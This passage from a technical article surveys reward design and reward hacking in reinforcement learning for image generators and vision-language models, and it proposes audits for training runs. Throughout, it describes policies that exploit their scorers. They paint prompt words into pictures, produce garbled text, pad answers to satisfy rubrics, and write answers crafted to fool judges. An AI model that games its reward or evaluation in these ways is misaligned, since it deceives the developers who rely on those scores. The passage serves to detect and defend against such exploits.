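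The scores being combined can also differ in scale. A detector's score can jump from 0 to 1, while the HPS scores for the two bird pictures differed by only 0.019, so the detector's score would usually determine the ranking in a plain average. To avoid this, Ban and colleagues standardise each component separately before adding them.

Their results with the image generator FLUX.2-dev suggest that what the scorers cover matters more than how many there are. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained version with the original on 1,000 prompts, so a win rate below 50% means training made the pictures worse. Training on the preference model alone gave 50.7%. A checklist of what the prompt asks for gave 36.6% alone, but 58.9% together with the preference model. A staged mixture of PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, GenEval and a text reader gave 29.0%, but it used a different training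 recipe, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Leaving only the uncheckable part to a model

A designer can split the task into separate criteria instead of having every scorer rate the whole output. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models with a method called RLR³. For each question, several large models write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, each labelled "essential" or "additional".

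If code can check a criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value out of the answer, and fixed code compares it with the stored target. The code can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points. About 61% of the criteria in the scorer's training data could be checked this way. For the rest, the same language model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a written reference.

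The language model never receives the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit the policy for it. When it extracts a value, it doesn't receive the target either. In one example, the question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The policy's answer described a "main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. The extractor returned an empty string, which the code scored as 0, while a judge gave the answer full credit.

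Yu and colleagues tested versions of the scorer on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The last three columns show how often each version gave undeserved credit.

| Scorer | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
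| Everything visible, including targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Judge only, no fixed code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The judge-only version was the most accurate on ordinary answers but among the easiest to fool, so testing only on ordinary answers would have led to choosing the wrong scorer. On answers written to fool it, even the full design gave undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria.

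The reward is a weighted sum of the criteria, but it drops to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. This stops a policy from making up for a wrong answer with extra detail. The rule can also be too harsh, because the program first stretches the scores within each group to make small differences visible. Suppose an answer scores 0.95 on two essential text-matching criteria, and the group's scores on each range from 0.92 to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, the stretching turns each 0.95 into 0.71. Both criteria then count as only partly satisfied, so the nearly perfect answer gets a reward of zero.

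Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared RLR³ with ordinary training on the final answer. Across 15 benchmarks, RLR³ averaged 77.7% accuracy versus 76.4% after training on the first dataset, 78.1% versus 76.4% on the second, and 78.2% versus 77.4% on the third. The untrained model scored 73.5%, so most of the gain over it came from checking final answers. For both methods, they used the same 15 benchmarks to pick the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates all the trained scores. They didn't train policies with the weaker scorers in the table, so it isn't known how much the hidden images and targets contributed to the gain.

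A designer can change the form of an answer so that code can check it, even when the criterion seems to require a judge, such as "explains what is wrong with the picture". In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. If the picture doesn't match, the model must draw a box around the error, and the reward is the overlap (IoU) between that box and a labelled one. The alternative was for the model to write an explanation, which a separate language model compared with a reference.

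Boxes and written explanations produced practically equal results, although the paper says that boxes perform better. On ViVerBench, which tests judgements of pictures, one model scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another scored 0.671 and 0.670. The advantage of boxes was speed. Scoring a box took 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 for an explanation, and using boxes shortened each training step by about a fifth.

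A bounding box shows where an error is but not what it is, so a verifier can mark the right object for the wrong reason and still get the reward. If the prompt asks for a cup and the picture has none, there may be no obvious place to put the box.

The way the two rewards are combined also affects the verdicts. In the joint version, a correct "match" earns 1, but a correct "mismatch" earns only the overlap of the box. If *p* is the probability that the picture is wrong, the expected rewards are

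"match": 1 − *p*

"mismatch": *p* × IoU

With a typical IoU of 0.5, answering "mismatch" earns the higher expected reward only when *p* exceeds two thirds, so the formula favours a lenient verifier. When Zhang and colleagues trained verdicts and boxes as separate tasks, the threshold returned to one half, and the two ViVerBench scores rose from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680. They attribute the gain to a steadier training signal for the boxes, since the joint version gives a box no reward when the verdict is wrong. The steadier signal and the lower threshold could both contribute.

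The finished verifier guided corrections to pictures and was not used as a reward for training a generator. With the generator Qwen-Image and an editing model, it raised the score on the world-knowledge benchmark WISE from 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the same system with an untrained verifier. These results don't show whether its verdicts would remain reliable over thousands of policy updates.

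### Giving the judge tools or known answers

Another approach keeps the policy as its own judge but gives it better evidence. In Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0-VL*, a single vision-language model alternates between two roles. As the Solver, it reasons about an image and can run code or crop the picture. As the Verifier, it goes through the solution step by step, can use the tools again, and gives each step a verdict from −1 to 1 and a confidence from 0 to 1. Apart from two penalty terms, the reward for a step is

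λ × tool score + verdict × confidence

If confidence falls below 0.7, the model tries to repair the step. The total reward is the sum of the step rewards, with later steps discounted, plus a reward for the final result.

Running code makes the calculations independent of the policy's weights, but reading the image still depends on them. Suppose a triangle has angles of 40° and 60°, and the model misreads the first as 50°. The code correctly calculates 180 − 50 − 60 = 70, so the Verifier has a tool result that supports 70° when the third angle is actually 80°. Cropping gives the model a second look at the label, but the same weights read it.

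The sum also favors longer solutions. If every step earns 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9, five steps earn 3.3 and ten earn 5.2, so splitting a solution into more easy steps could raise the reward. Averaging over the steps would remove this incentive.

The ablations show that the whole system benefits from tools. The model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 69.2 over the five reported scores, compared with 67.4 without repair, 64.7 without tools, 63.2 without reinforcement learning and 61.5 for the original model. But the ablation removed tools from both roles, so it doesn't isolate their effect on self-evaluation. Measuring that would require removing them from the Verifier alone.

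Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe their training as free of external rewards, but their appendix reports two epochs of reinforcement learning on external correctness signals before one epoch of self-evaluation. GPT-5 and a larger Qwen model also wrote the initial training examples, and some training questions came from benchmarks that were also used for testing. The results therefore support tool use in general more than self-evaluation with tools.

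*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's judgement out of the reward. It rewards the policy by exact match against known answers, then reuses the checked answers to teach the same model to say whether an answer is right, choose the better of two, and correct a wrong one. The labels come from the exact-match rule, so the model can't raise its reward by approving its own mistakes. This is a stricter version of anchoring a judge with a few known answers.

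| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Seven mathematics benchmarks | Judging benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Answering and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Training the model to judge answers improved its answering, and vice versa. The paper says better judging produces better training signals for the policy, but the rule supplies the reward, so any benefit has to come through the shared weights.

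SPARK's score of 58.8 also appears to include a step after training in which the model checks and revises its answers. With this step, the model trained only to answer scored 56.6, which reduces SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. The untrained model fell from 49.1 to 39.9 when it revised its own answers, so self-checking can make answers much worse if the model hasn't learned to judge them.

SPARK needs a known answer for every training question. Its judge might later score tasks without one, and it improved on judging benchmarks that go beyond mathematics, but Liu, Zang and colleagues did not use it as a reward for such tasks.

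### Penalties for exploits already seen

A team can also train once, look for exploits and block them in the next run. After training FLUX.2-dev on preference, checklist and constraint rewards, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best checkpoint. Garbled text and unwanted photorealism, two of the exploits mentioned earlier, recurred. The constraint reward, which penalises unwanted additions, applied only to prompts that call for strict adherence.

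A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked for these two faults during training. It can detect garbled text from a single picture. For photorealism, it compares the new picture with one the original generator made from the same prompt, because a drift in style is easier to see next to a reference.

The detectors can only lower a picture's preference score. If they find an exploit in a picture that scored 1.8 standard deviations above the batch average, its preference score becomes 0, while a negative score stays as it is. The table shows win rates against the original generator when the reward includes Ban and colleagues' own preference model.

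| Use of the exploit detectors | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Extra reward for passing | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Veto only where the fault matters | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| First and fourth models merged | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The veto worked much better than an extra reward for passing, but the model trained with it was no better overall than the one trained without detectors. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the other model, but the veto model won less often for other reasons. Averaging the two models' weight changes gave the best result, though with 1,000 prompts a difference of two points could be chance.

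In blind votes on a public leaderboard, the merged model scored 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Its 12-point lead over the model trained without detectors was within the margin of error. Ban and colleagues work for the company that runs the leaderboard, and they trained each version only once.

The veto doesn't always rank a vetoed picture below clean ones. Ban and colleagues standardise preference scores over the whole batch, which contains many prompts, so the vetoed picture's score of 0 equals the batch average. If every clean picture for a prompt scores below that average, the vetoed picture still ranks above them on preference. A veto also can't cover exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

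### A mixed reward for four watercolour giraffes

For the prompt "a watercolour of four giraffes", a tool can count the giraffes, but checking the style needs judgement. Let *c* be Liu and colleagues' partial credit for the count, with a minimum of 0, and let *s* be the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture is a watercolour. A plain average of *c* and *s* is easy to exploit. The policy might raise *s* by painting the word "watercolour" into a photographic picture, much as the generator trained with DDPO wrote numbers in its pictures.

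A safer version borrows the priority for essential criteria from RLR³ and the veto from Ban and colleagues:

R = 0.5 × *c* + 0.5 × *g* × (1 − *v*) × *s*

Here *g* is 1 if the count is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 if a text reader detects writing that wasn't requested in the prompt. The scores below are invented.

| Picture | *c* | *s* | Plain average | Advantage | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
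| Four giraffes, simple watercolour | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.72 | 0.90 | +1.51 |
| Two giraffes, beautiful watercolour | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.24 | 0.25 | −1.29 |
| Four photographic giraffes with the word "watercolour" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | +1.04 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Four photographic giraffes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | −1.53 | 0.55 | 0 |

The plain average reinforces the exploit most strongly. The mixed reward reinforces only the correct picture and discourages the exploit.

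This depends on the detector counting painted giraffes as well as photographed ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval's detector makes errors on clip art, so it may make errors on watercolours too. If it finds only three giraffes in the first picture, *c* is 0.75 and *g* is 0, so the picture loses all credit for style and its reward falls from 0.90 to 0.375. The photographic picture then has the highest reward in the group, and GRPO trains the policy away from watercolour.

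Before training, a developer could have people count the giraffes in 100 watercolours and compare their counts with the detector's. If the detector does badly, a vision-language model could count the giraffes in paintings instead. The score would then rely more on the model's judgement, but the error would depend less on the style.

### Auditing a training run

A rising reward doesn't show that a design of this kind works, because the reward also rises when the policy exploits it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained policies on rubric scores in medicine and science, then had three judges from different model families evaluate the results. The evaluation separates two causes of failure. The training scorer may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but be worse in ways they don't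 cover.

With weak scorers, the training reward rose a great deal, but the gains didn't carry over to the panel. Exploitation of the scorers grew during training and followed a few patterns. Scorers gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, treated implied content as stated, or accepted content only roughly on topic. Stronger scorers reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

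Stronger scorers also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics that mainly list what an answer should contain reward a policy for adding material, as the keyword list did in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

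An audit therefore needs at least two measurements besides the training reward:

| Held-out scorer, same criteria | Overall comparison with the starting model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | Any result | The policy exploits the training scorer |
| Improvement | Worse | The criteria leave out something important |
| Improvement | Better | A real gain, unless the judges share a blind spot |

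The held-out scorer should come from a different model family from the training scorer and should not have been used to write the criteria or choose the checkpoint. In Ban and colleagues' study, Gemini models wrote the checklists and filtered the prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the best checkpoints. The merged model's win rate was 66.0% when judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 57.2% when judged by GPT-5.4. When PickScore was the preference reward, the win rates from the two judges were nearly equal, at 62.6% and 62.3%, so Gemini's involvement can't fully explain the difference.

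One held-out judge may not be enough. Ban and colleagues also trained a second generator, Ideogram-4, on the preference and checklist rewards. The trained model beat the original only 40.1% of the time when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, but 57.9% of the time when GPT-5.4 was, so the two verdicts conflict on whether training helped. A panel like POMMS, the group of caption judges, would give a single verdict but wouldn't show which judge was right.

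People therefore have to rate some of the outputs. The most useful ones to rate are those with the highest reward, because training reinforces these and a successful exploit will be among them. Mixing in the starting model's outputs for the same prompts, and hiding which model made which, helps prevent raters from favouring the trained model. Raters also need a random sample, since the highest-reward outputs don't show how common a fault is overall.

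Small samples can miss rare exploits. If raters find no exploits in 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). They would need to find none in about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. If they find 20 in 100, the rate is probably between 13% and 29%. Raters can also start with prompts where the reward rose but the held-out score didn't, an approach similar to Yao and colleagues' Newly Rewarded Failure Rate.

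The comparison with the starting model should cover abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In the giraffe example, these would include anatomy, variety between random seeds, and handling of prompts that mention neither numbers nor watercolour. If the grader changes during training, the team should also have it rescore a fixed set of old outputs.

Before the run begins, the team should decide when to stop it, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. For example, the team could save a checkpoint every 100 steps, then stop and return to an earlier one if the held-out score falls twice in a row while the training reward rises. With human preference scores as the held-out measure, this rule would have stopped Ba and colleagues' CLIP run by step 400.

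Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge, a "self-internalization gap" calculated from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its outputs. The gap tracked the panel's ratings and detected when a policy trained with a weak scorer had stopped improving. It takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, but it comes from the policy itself, and the evidence so far covers only medicine and science.

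Every use of a held-out scorer makes it a little less independent. If a team tries ten reward designs and keeps the one that the held-out scorer rates highest, the team has begun to optimise for that scorer too. The final evaluation then needs new prompts, scored by people or a model that had no part in these choices.
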